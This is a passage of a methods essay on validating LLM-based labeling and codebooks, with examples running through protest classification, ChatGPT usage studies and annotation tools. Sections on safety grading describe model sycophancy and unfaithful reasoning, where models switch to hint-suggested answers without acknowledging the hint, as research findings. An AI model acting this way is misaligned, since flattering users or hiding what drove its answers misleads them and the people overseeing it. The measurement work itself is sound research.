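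Multiple-choice questions have a right answer, whereas a gap in a codebook leaves several labels possible. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Kim and colleagues included one task closer to annotation, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. But they measured these errors against people's ratings. If a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would seem to have rated it too generously, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

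Neither study shows that people's readings vary more than models' do. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison by Wenger and Kenett that did include people, which found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. For codebooks, a direct test would be to remove a rule on purpose and see whether people disagree with each other about the affected texts more often than models do. The 14-study replication can't replace such a test, because it looks for gaps only where the three researchers disagreed. If they and the models all read a rule the same way, the texts it affects count as clear.

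### Comparing texts and comparing tasks

Baumann and colleagues studied 37 annotation tasks and found no link between how well annotators agreed on a task and how often a model's labels led to a wrong conclusion. This need not conflict with the 14-study replication, because Baumann and colleagues compared whole tasks, while Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within tasks. In the 14 studies, the models' disagreement score was roughly three times as high on texts where the researchers split as on texts where they agreed, both in the studies with higher human agreement and in those with lower agreement. Averaged over all texts, however, the score was about 0.11 in the first group and 0.14 in the second. The averages are close because the researchers agreed on most texts in both groups. Someone who compared only whole tasks could easily conclude that disagreement among people and disagreement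 among models are barely related.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. In the earlier comparison of big-city and small-town papers, counting ten strikes as protests made the difference significant because all ten were in big-city papers. If the strikes had been split evenly between the two kinds of paper, the difference would hardly have changed. Annotators might disagree about the strikes equally often in both cases, so their agreement doesn't predict whether the conclusion will be wrong.

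### Searching a company's rules for gaps

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, and these rules can have gaps and contradictions, as a codebook can. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to look for these flaws. They had models write more than 410,000 requests that bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising their company's board that a move to the cloud will cut costs by 50%, with no caveats.

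Twelve models answered the requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favored each of the two values on a scale from 0 to 6, and the spread of these ratings was the measure of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

When five very different answers all comply with the rules, the rules are underspecified in the same sense that a codebook can be, because they permit incompatible responses. This happened for 17.9% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges accepted all five answers. Whether this is a defect depends on whether OpenAI wanted the rules to settle such differences.

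When none of the five answers to a request complies, the rules may contradict each other. All five answers failed for 5.1% of the strongly disputed requests, compared with 1.1% of requests drawn at random. When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the figure rose from 0.7% for the least disputed to 9.7% for the most disputed. But five failures don't prove a contradiction, since a sixth answer might have complied. The verdicts are also uncertain, because the three judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42).

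Zhang and colleagues read some of the cases where the judges disagreed and found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because it left out well-established theories. The rules require factual accuracy but don't specify whether an omission violates it, much as the student's prompt doesn't specify whether a strike is a protest.

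The study also has an example of the main objection, a case that a search limited to requests on which the models disagreed would have missed. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the Model Spec says models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. One could defend the refusal by citing the Spec's rules on accuracy, so the case at least reveals a tension in the document.

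### When two labels are defensible

Most labeling prompts make a model choose one label even if the definition permits two. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects ratings of qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness. It distinguishes a forced choice, where a rater picks one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

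Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is toxic. Six think that only "no" is reasonable, and four think that both "yes" and "no" are. If those four choose "no" when in doubt, requiring a single answer produces ten identical labels and hides the ambiguity. If they choose "yes", it produces a 6–4 split, although nobody's view of the comment has changed. A model may also choose differently from people in doubtful cases, so the two can appear to disagree even when both would mark the same answers as reasonable.

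The usual way of comparing models, against forced-choice labels, can lead a researcher to choose the wrong one. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as raters of toxicity, this comparison selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers.

The student could adapt response sets by having each model list every label that the prompt permits, instead of choosing one. Thirteen models that would all label the bus drivers "protest" might also list "no protest" as permitted. Guerdan and colleagues designed response sets to validate ratings, not to find missing rules, so this use is untested.

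Ke and colleagues collected five human labels per item and counted a model's label as correct if at least two annotators chose it. On a yes-or-no question that splits the annotators three to two, either answer counts as correct. This is fair if both labels are defensible under a complete definition. But if the annotators split because the guidelines lack a rule, a model can get a perfect score even though the rule is still missing.

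### Bounds for ambiguous texts

A researcher can also leave ambiguous texts undecided and report how much they could affect the result. Suppose that out of 1,000 articles, 200 clearly report a protest, 700 clearly don't, and 100 are ambiguous under the definition. The share of articles that report a protest is 20% if none of the ambiguous ones count and 30% if they all do. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting this range, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds, instead of choosing a label for each ambiguous text.

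A researcher can estimate the bounds without having people read every article. The researcher marks articles as ambiguous where the models disagree, then corrects the count using a random sample that people read, much as in prediction-powered inference. Suppose the models disagree about 60 of the 1,000 articles. In a random sample of 100, people find 10 ambiguous articles, but the models disagreed about only 6. The count from model disagreement is therefore too low by 4 articles per 100, or about 40 in the archive, and the corrected count is 100. People reading the sample can find ambiguous articles on which all the models agreed, so the method doesn't depend on the models having different readings.

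Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to the study of climate security, which asks which countries present climate change as a security threat in their speeches at the United Nations. Even with a more detailed codebook, they judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous. At that rate, the estimated share of passages that present climate change as a security threat would have a range 12 percentage points wide, depending on how the ambiguous ones were labeled. The study's question requires a regression, so they calculated the lowest and highest values each result could take under different labels for the ambiguous passages. Different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Design-based supervised learning, which assumes one correct label per text, gave a much narrower range.

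The bounds are too narrow if readers of the sample don't notice that a text is ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise readers to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another label. But this only helps if the other label occurs to them. If the 100 ambiguous articles are all about strikes, the models label strikes as protests, and the student takes for granted that they are, the student will count the articles as clear cases and report exactly 30%.

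## How often definitions are checked in practice

The student with the one-line prompt loses a check only compared with researchers who would have made it. Two reviews of published papers give a rough idea of how often researchers checked their definitions before prompting became common.

### What papers reported about human labels

Geiger and colleagues found 74 papers in which people had labeled new data, mostly tweets, to train a classifier. Of these, 43.2% reported giving the annotators definitions or examples, and 47.3% gave no information about instructions. In the remaining seven papers (9.5%), the annotators got only the text of the question, much like a model given the prompt "Classify as protest: yes/no".

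In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie and colleagues (2024) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, most of them from 2018 or later. People had labeled or written the texts in 298 of them.

| Practice reported | Geiger and colleagues (74 papers) | Klie and colleagues (298 publications) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions or guidelines | 43% | 60% |
| Pilot study | – | 22% |
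| Training for annotators | 15% | 18% |
| Agreement between annotators | 35% | 52% |

The first row applies a looser standard to the datasets, because Klie and colleagues also counted papers that only described the labeling scheme or showed the annotators' screen. A guideline or an agreement score improves a definition only if somebody acts on it, and only about 10% of the 298 publications reported refining their guidelines after a pilot.

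Actual practice may have been better than these figures show, since authors don't mention everything they do. Klie and colleagues suspect that many more projects trained their annotators than reported it. But they also call their figures optimistic, because their sample favors popular datasets from leading conferences. One person coded all the publications, so the review has no agreement score for its own coding.

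Unchecked machine labels also predate prompting. The other 293 publications took their labels from crawled data or automatic rules, and only 16 reported that people had validated the labels.

Reporting of annotation methods has since improved, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which covered 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. But papers still often leave out how annotators were trained, how disagreements were resolved and how well the annotators agreed, especially when the task is to rate the output of models.

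### Advice about model labels

The nearest figure for labels made by language models comes from a literature review by Baumann and colleagues, who collected 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that test models as annotators for social science or give guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommended using models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 (56.5%) disregarded validation.

This 56.5% describes papers that test or recommend a method, whereas the 47.3% of older papers that gave no information about instructions were studies that produced labels. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that practice has become worse. Someone who follows a paper that doesn't mention validation may still label a sample by hand.

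The two reviews also covered different checks. If the student published a long prompt that nobody had tested, Geiger and colleagues would count the paper among those that gave definitions, while Baumann and colleagues would look for a test of the labels. To measure a change, reviewers would have to ask the same question about both periods, such as how often someone other than the definition's author applied it to a sample of texts.

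*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, distinguishes papers that compare a model's ratings with people's from those that only report both. If the model rated one set of texts and people rated another, the paper contains human ratings but no validation of the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which covers 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between models and experts in many settings, but agreement varied considerably with the task, the rating instructions and the model. A good result in one project is therefore weak evidence about another with different instructions.

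These figures cover only published research. A company that uses a prompt to sort customer complaints may check its definition more carefully than academics do, or it may not check it at all.

### Two reviews that tested their own prompts

Kunilovskaya and colleagues couldn't read 1,603 papers themselves, so they used a prompted classifier. They first ran pilots and group discussions to settle 26 categories of information, such as who the annotators were and how many worked on each text. At least two people then coded each paper in a test collection, discussed their disagreements, and brought in a third person where necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alpha of 0.606 against the final labels, compared with 0.585 between the human annotators. The final test collection had only 41 papers and cost an estimated €6,300 in working time.

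The set originally had 61 papers, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues dropped those where they could not agree on the number of annotation tasks, as well as complex papers that seemed to contain more than three. The alpha therefore measures agreement only on the clearer papers, while the model also had to label the less clear ones in the full collection.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how people evaluate long machine-written texts, refined its prompt on 26 papers and tested it on 125 others. It reports the model's answers only for questions where accuracy exceeded 75%. This removes questions that the model handles badly, whether the problem lies in the model or the question. But when a question has the same answer for most papers, a model can reach high accuracy by always giving that answer.

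### Work and personal messages on ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is among the largest uses of prompted classifiers in research. It found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use. David Deming, a co-author, explains on forklightning that GPT-5 labeled individual messages and could use the previous ten as context. Other prompts sorted messages into 24 topics and into Asking, Doing and Expressing.

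The definition of work was a single question, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reuses and prints in full. The question is whether the user's last message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". The only example of work is rewriting a complaint to a personnel department, and the only example of non-work is asking whether ice reduces pimples.

This prompt leaves unclear whether homework or practice for a job interview counts as work. In Deming's figures, tutoring and teaching make up 10.2% of messages, and non-work use makes up 73%. If the classifier labeled all the tutoring and teaching messages as non-work, counting them as work would lower the non-work share to about 63%. The growth in non-work use over time could still be real. A later study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), avoids the problem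 by giving coursework its own category.

The OpenAI team compared its prompts with human judgment on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, rather than on the messages it was studying. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains that the researchers did not read users' messages, to protect privacy. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post about the study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 149 conversations. Agreement between the human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for the topic and only 0.13 for the quality of the interaction, so the annotators probably didn't share a definition of quality.

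Privacy is a good reason not to read the messages, but it also rules out reading the mislabeled texts, the most informative part of a codebook audit. If ChatGPT's users often send a kind of message that is rare in WildChat, a gap in the definition that affects those messages could easily go unnoticed.

In the blog post's example of such a gap, a user asks how to make an email look more professional. The classifier labeled this Asking, but the blogger would have chosen Doing because the user wants a better email. The prompt defines Asking as seeking information or advice and Doing as requesting that ChatGPT perform a task, so both labels are defensible.

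The four-country study compared its classifier for these three categories with hand labels on 194 conversations. F1 was 0.84 for Asking and 0.77 for Doing. For Expressing, recall was 0.78 but precision was only 0.35, so the classifier used the label about 2.2 times as often as the annotators did (0.78 / 0.35). The study attributes this overuse to conversations that combine a request with personal disclosures, and treats its figure for Expressing as an upper bound.

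Part of the mismatch may arise because the definition was written for single messages and has no rule for labeling a whole conversation. The model labeled each message, and the conversation received the majority label, whereas the annotators labeled whole conversations. If someone complains about a landlord in three messages and asks for legal advice in a fourth, the majority label is Expressing, but an annotator could reasonably choose Asking.

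### A label that measured something else

Microsoft's study of its Copilot chatbot, *Working with AI* (2025), matched conversations to a standard list of work activities. On a held-out test set, kappa was about 0.51 between people and 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, because almost every activity on the list is irrelevant to any given conversation.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a prompted classifier to decide whether WildChat users had completed their tasks. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.25, and the model agreed with them at 0.29 and 0.12. When the researchers examined the conversations that the model had labeled "incomplete", they found that many contained no task, including some in which the user had written only "Hi."

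The definition had no rule for conversations without a task. The researchers kept the labels but reinterpreted "completion" as a rough measure of how concrete the user's task was. Without the human check, they might have reported that the chatbot often fails people who had only greeted it.

### Grading sycophancy

Safety researchers use prompted classifiers to measure undesirable behavior in models, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether a response suggests that the user did something wrong. Three of the study's five authors each labeled the same 300 responses. GPT-4o matched their majority label 81.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.63), while the three agreed with one another 75.2% of the time.

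The model's apparent advantage over the annotators may arise because it is compared with a majority label, which varies less than one person's. With two possible labels and three annotators, pairwise agreement of 75.2% means the average annotator matched the majority about 88% of the time. That figure is somewhat too high for a fair comparison with the model, because each annotator's own label counts toward the majority.

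GPT-4o's question also doesn't fully match what people mean by sycophancy, since a user who did nothing wrong deserves a reassuring answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a stricter definition with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response worse. Three annotators applied this definition to 48 conversations and reached an alpha of 0.67 on the final label, but only 0.46 on whether there was a cue. Honest reassurance would not count as sycophancy under this definition, so the two approaches could give different rates for the same responses.

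A grader can also be reliable on one label and unreliable on another. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), kappa between the grading model and each of three authors was at least 0.90 on whether an answer was sycophantic and at least 0.83 on whether the reasoning was, but only 0.28 to 0.48 on the type of drift in the reasoning.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two model judges to grade AI tutors, and its authors reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed, labeling 520 of them sycophantic. A rule that required both judges to flag a response would have missed all 520. The authors also reviewed 100 random cases on which the judges agreed and found 10 sycophantic responses that both had passed.

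Many of these studies treat a model as good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used a model to rate 10,022 conversations, found that the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. It suggests the model may be more accurate than people. If people are right 84% of the time and the model 93%, two people would agree about 73% of the time, and a person and the model about 79%.

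But a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other even when neither reading of a definition is right. Suppose 70% of people read a vague definition one way and 30% the other. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always follows the popular reading agrees with a random person 70% of the time. A vague definition lowers agreement between people, which makes that level of agreement easier for a model to match.

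People and models can also make the same mistake. Pita describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details.

### Three graders for unfaithful reasoning

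Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers want to know whether this text is faithful, meaning it reveals what influenced the answer. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, a grader checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had switched its answer after a hint. The first grader searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and rated 74.4% of the cases faithful. The second, called the pipeline, sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer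 and rated 69.7% of the cases faithful.

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet on three of the five types of hint. Metadata hints put the answer in information attached to the question, and grader hints reveal what an automatic grader will accept.

| Type of hint | Cases | Faithful by pipeline | Faithful by Sonnet | Faithful only by pipeline | Faithful only by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
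| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| All five types | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 |

Young attributes the gap to two definitions of faithfulness. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and then argues for B on chemical grounds alone. This reasoning passes the word search because it mentions the hint, but it fails Sonnet's stricter test because it doesn't present the hint as a reason for the answer. The explanation fits the results for sycophancy hints very well, since nearly all the disagreements there go in one direction.

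The difference between the two tests can't explain all 2,768 disagreements. Reasoning that relies on a hint has to mention it, so any case that passes the stricter test should also pass the looser one, but 722 cases passed only the stricter test. The pipeline may have missed some mentions, perhaps because it cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters before sending it to the panel. The graders also used different models.

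Two graders can produce similar rates while labeling many cases differently. On grader hints, their rates differed by only 2.9 points even though they disagreed on 543 cases (19%), because most of the disagreements canceled out. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that produced the data, describes the graders' agreement as substantial on most models, but kappa across all cases was 0.28.

The choice of grader also affects which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the pipeline and 74.8% under Sonnet. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, using a different prompt and a different version of the model.

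Young doesn't claim that any grader is correct, and recommends reporting a range of results from several. A range shows that the measurement is uncertain, but it mixes the effect of the definition with the effect of the grader. One could separate them by having the same model grade every case twice, once for whether the reasoning mentions the hint and once for whether it relies on the hint, and having people label a sample under each definition.

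## Labeling examples while writing the prompt

The student can still label some articles by hand before running the prompt on the rest. Fifty labels are too few to train most classifiers, but they are enough to compare with a model's output, and the student can try a revised definition on the same fifty articles within minutes. A team with a supervised classifier would have to relabel its training data first. One could therefore argue that prompting keeps the check on the definition but makes it easier and optional. The strength of that argument depends on what people learn about their categories from labeling a few examples, and on what they change when a label and the definition conflict.

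### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people work out what they wanted from a language model while they graded its outputs. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check such outputs automatically. The user lists criteria for a good output, with suggestions from GPT-4, and marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen writes several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the user's marks.

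Nine practitioners experienced in building such products each tried it for up to 40 minutes. Nearly all worked on the same task, in which GPT-3.5 picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described them. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

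Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Five of the nine did both. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also gave a bad grade twice just to stay consistent with earlier grades, without thinking the output was bad.

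Grading also showed that participants could mean different things by the same criterion. All of them had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet said "#Nike", the model should not list Nike at all. Another wanted Nike listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the hash sign, and its results matched only the second participant's grades.

These people graded a model's outputs instead of sorting newspaper articles, but a grade is a label and a criterion is part of a task definition. The finding is early and comes from nine people in single short sessions, and nobody measured whether the later criteria were better. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants adapted them to whatever the model produced. The student's criteria are more likely to settle, because old newspaper articles don't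 change when the student edits the prompt.

EvalGen let users grade some outputs before choosing criteria, but only two of the nine participants in the study did. One of them chose this option because it seemed to need the least thought, and later decided it had been the right way to start. A participant who had skipped this step said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

### Learning from examples or copying them

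The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have corrected a rule that rejected useful outputs, or the participants may have lowered their standard to fit what the model happened to do. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this question directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Their participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant read a request to a language model, such as a question about losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers from different models and could change or add criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

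Some of the new criteria corrected real omissions. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the study describes as potentially harmful, a dietitian added a rule against both. Others described features of the answers on the screen. One answer opened by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to say "right away" whether a product was ideal. Experts who had not mentioned layout before began asking for bulleted lists. The language models' new criteria mostly restated what the answers already contained.

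A criterion that comes from an example can still be a good one, and answers probably should open with the verdict. But everyone saw the same three answers, and Szymanski and colleagues did not test the new criteria on others, so we can't tell whether the criteria reflect insight or overfitting, which means tailoring a rule too closely to the cases at hand. The student could overfit too. If every protest in the first batch of articles takes place in a street, the student might write "in the street" into the definition and later wrongly exclude a sit-in at a university library.

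### Labels, rules and prompts compared

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko et al., 2024) is the most direct comparison of the old and new ways of defining a category. Its 37 participants had no programming experience and were mostly undergraduates at two American universities. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and built filters to remove comments they didn't want. The comments were real ones from a political news channel, chosen so that about half were toxic according to an automatic score.

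Each participant first labeled 100 comments "keep" or "remove", which served as that person's test set. The participant then built a filter in each of three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- **Labeling.** The participant labeled more comments, and a small classifier learned from them. After each batch, the system picked the comments it was least certain about for the next one.
- **Rules.** The participant listed words and phrases that a comment must or must not contain. The system suggested synonyms and caught variant spellings.
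- **Prompting.** The participant described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if desired, and a version of GPT-4 from 2023 applied the description.

The table shows the average differences between the finished filters. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting minus labeling | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
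| Prompting minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labeling | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompted filters caught many more of the unwanted comments but were no more accurate overall. Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments on average, so a gain of 0.2 in recall means about seven more caught. For accuracy to stay the same, the filters must also have removed about seven more comments that people wanted to keep. That is better for someone who mainly wants to avoid abuse, but not for someone who worries about silencing ordinary viewers.

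Prompting was also the fastest method. The prompted filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and participants looked at only 53 comments while building them, compared with 133 for labeling and 127 for rules. The prompted filters then stopped improving, while the other two kinds kept improving from a lower level. Participants had trouble explaining differences of degree to the model, such as the difference between calling someone a fool and a serious attack. Refining a category of unwanted comment took more thought than adding a new one, and participants tended to add new ones.

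Participants who could recognize what they disliked but couldn't describe it found labeling easiest. Those with a clear, general idea of what to remove, such as calls for violence, preferred prompting because they didn't have to think of every relevant word or wait for a suitable comment to label. Rules worked best for avoiding a specific topic, such as a bombing. When asked which method they would use in real life, the participants had no clear favorite.

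These results complicate the argument that human labeling forces people to define their categories. The labeling system did not require a definition, and some participants liked it because they could leave their preferences unstated. Writing a prompt made some of them reflect on what they wanted, and others found this tiring. Having to explain a category to someone else is therefore what forces people to define it. They have to do this for hired annotators and, to some extent, in a prompt, but not when they label examples alone for a classifier.

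The experiment can't show what people lose when they prompt without labeling, because every participant labeled 100 comments before writing a prompt. Wang and colleagues had them do this to become familiar with the task. The labeling may have improved the prompts, since participants had already seen the difficult comments. The test labels may also have become outdated. If a participant's idea of an unwanted comment changed while they were building a filter, a filter that matched the new idea would have scored lower against the old labels.

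Many participants who got stuck with a prompt returned to the older methods on their own. They pasted misclassified comments into the prompt as examples, or wrote lists of forbidden words. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool built around this habit. The user writes a short description and labels comments on which the model's answers are inconsistent. Later, the tool summarizes patterns in the filter's mistakes and proposes edits to the prompt for the user to choose from. The user can also change the original labels. In an experiment with 16 people, all preferred this way of improving a filter to a fully automatic one, although the filters performed about equally well.

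### Criteria from comparisons

Attune, a system by Chopra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, has a model propose the criteria and asks people to correct them. It rates texts on a scale instead of sorting them into categories. One of its tasks is to rate how urgently the casualties of a disaster need care, from 1 to 4. It works in five steps:

1. A model compares many pairs of patient descriptions, picks the more urgent case in each pair or declares a tie, and gives reasons.
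2. The model condenses these reasons into a list of criteria, such as whether the patient responds.
3. A program finds the scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible.
4. The system describes each score by a rule based on the criteria.
5. The user inspects the scores, criteria and rules and corrects any of them. The program then computes new scores that respect the corrections.

Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation each used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes. They scored three to eight texts themselves and mostly accepted the proposed criteria, though five deleted some and five added one or two. An emergency surgeon, for example, added age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. After first inspecting the criteria, participants rarely returned to them.

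A handful of labels is enough to notice a missing criterion but not to measure accuracy. If a system matches four of five randomly chosen labels, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. These experts often scored a text because they disagreed with the system, so their labels weren't a random sample.

Chopra and colleagues also tested Attune without users, on three datasets with existing expert scores. They compared it with an ordinary scoring prompt, which the program GEPA improved automatically when given examples. The table shows how often each method matched the expert's score exactly.

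| Task | Method | Task description only | One labeled example per score | Written scoring guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster patients | Prompt | 36% | 46% | 78% |
| Disaster patients | Attune | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| Student essays | Prompt | 12% | 31% | 41% |
| Student essays | Attune | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Product searches | Prompt | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Product searches | Attune | 56% | 57% | 62% |

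Written guidelines helped more than the examples in every row, so three to six labels were a poor substitute for a full definition. The examples may also have helped Attune less than the results suggest. The patient task has only 86 records, and Attune gives the four example patients exactly the scores it was given for them. If the accuracy figure includes those four, they could account for the whole rise from 60% to 63%.

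In Attune, the user decides whether a label or a rule is wrong. A user who disagrees with a patient's score can fix it, and the system will rewrite its rules to describe the new result. Or the user can edit a rule, which changes the score of every patient it covers. But a user who only fixes scores may never notice that a rule has changed for the worse. Chopra and colleagues warn that the criteria are the model's explanations for its comparisons, not necessarily the real causes, and that presenting them as rules can create a false sense of objectivity.

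### Labels that always win

*Goldsmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short definition and 15 texts labeled by experts. A model uses the definition to label the texts, and a program measures how far its labels are from the experts'. A model then reads the worst errors, explains which part of the definition caused them, and writes several revised definitions. The program tests each revision on the same texts and accepts it only if the total error falls. The process repeats for up to 30 rounds.

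The main test was to find the names of people, organizations and places in texts in 52 languages. With the final definition, GPT-5.5 labeled 14 of the 15 texts correctly. When a model rewrote the definition without seeing any errors, the best result was seven correct. On texts outside the 15, the improved definition raised F1 only from 0.724 to 0.728. Adding similar labeled texts to the prompt raised it to 0.740, and adding 193 corrected texts raised it to 0.817.

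The result for the definition alone suggests that most of what the program learned from the 15 texts applied only to them. Another comparison makes the definition look more important, but it is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues put the original definition back into the full system, with the corrected texts, F1 fell from 0.817 to 0.666. That is lower than the 0.724 the original definition achieved on its own, which is hard to explain if the corrected texts are useful.

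The definition's wording is further evidence of this. It grew from about 430 to 1,250 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and gained rules on when to mark a direct address to a deity, how to treat "harbor installation" names, and why a "training package" is not an organization. Rules this specific probably came from individual texts among the 15. The definition also includes the instruction to "use dataset-style minimalism", which asks for imitation of the existing labels instead of explaining what a name is. The paper prints a shorter version for actual use, without this phrase.

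If one of the 15 labels is wrong, the procedure cannot detect it. Suppose the student uses it for protests and, after skimming an article about a peaceful trade union march, labels it "no". The model follows the definition and answers "yes", which the program counts as an error. A revision that excludes union marches removes the error, so the program accepts it, and all 15 labels now match. If 300 of the 10,000 articles in the archive are about peaceful union marches, the new rule mislabels all 300. A person who reread the article would have corrected the label and kept the definition, which is one of the possible verdicts in Tai and Li's codebook audit.

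Labeling fresh articles would probably reveal this mistake. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one union march, and this time the student would presumably label it correctly. But fresh articles would not reveal a mistake that the student makes every time, such as treating every union march as a strike.

### A plan for the protest classifier

The student can combine the useful parts of these methods without special software. Suppose again that the archive has 10,000 articles and the student wants only peaceful protests. About 20% of the articles report a peaceful protest, 10% report a violent protest, and 4% report a strike without a demonstration.

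The student writes a short draft definition, then labels 50 random articles before seeing the model's answers, to avoid copying them. The labels are "yes", "no" and "unsure", with a note explaining each "unsure". The sample will probably contain about ten peaceful protests, five violent ones and two strikes. The strikes will probably raise the question an annotator would have asked. The sample can miss rarer problems, because a kind of article that makes up 1% of the archive has only a 39% chance of appearing in it. To look for those, the student can add articles on which several models disagree, but should exclude them from any estimate for the whole archive.

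The student now runs "Classify as protest: yes/no" on the same articles and reviews the disputed ones. Suppose the student was unsure about the two strikes, and the model disagrees with the student on six other articles. Five describe riots, which the model counts as protests, so the definition needs a rule that excludes them. The sixth describes a peaceful march, but the student skimmed it and labeled it "no", so that label needs correcting. The student still has to decide whether the two strikes count, because neither the labels nor the model can settle this. Since the study is about crowds that voters can see, the student might exclude strikes unless a demonstration accompanies them.

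For each new rule, the student writes down a reason based on the research question. For example, the student can exclude riots because the study is about peaceful protest, but not just because doing so fixes article 31. The student then relabels all 50 articles with the new definition, because the early labels may reflect an earlier idea of what counts as a protest. If possible, a second person also labels the articles, using only the written definition. This is the only step that can reveal a rule the student follows but has never written down.

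The first 50 articles served as a development set, so the student draws 100 new ones at random and labels them from the revised text before running the model. If the student labels 20 of them as peaceful protests and the model finds 17 of those, its recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. The student can also use the 100 labels to correct the model's estimate of how common protests are.

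| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label 50 articles | Cases the student hadn't thought about | Rare cases, and cases the student finds obvious |
| Inspect disputes | Gaps that the model fills differently, and careless labels | Gaps that the student and the model fill the same way |
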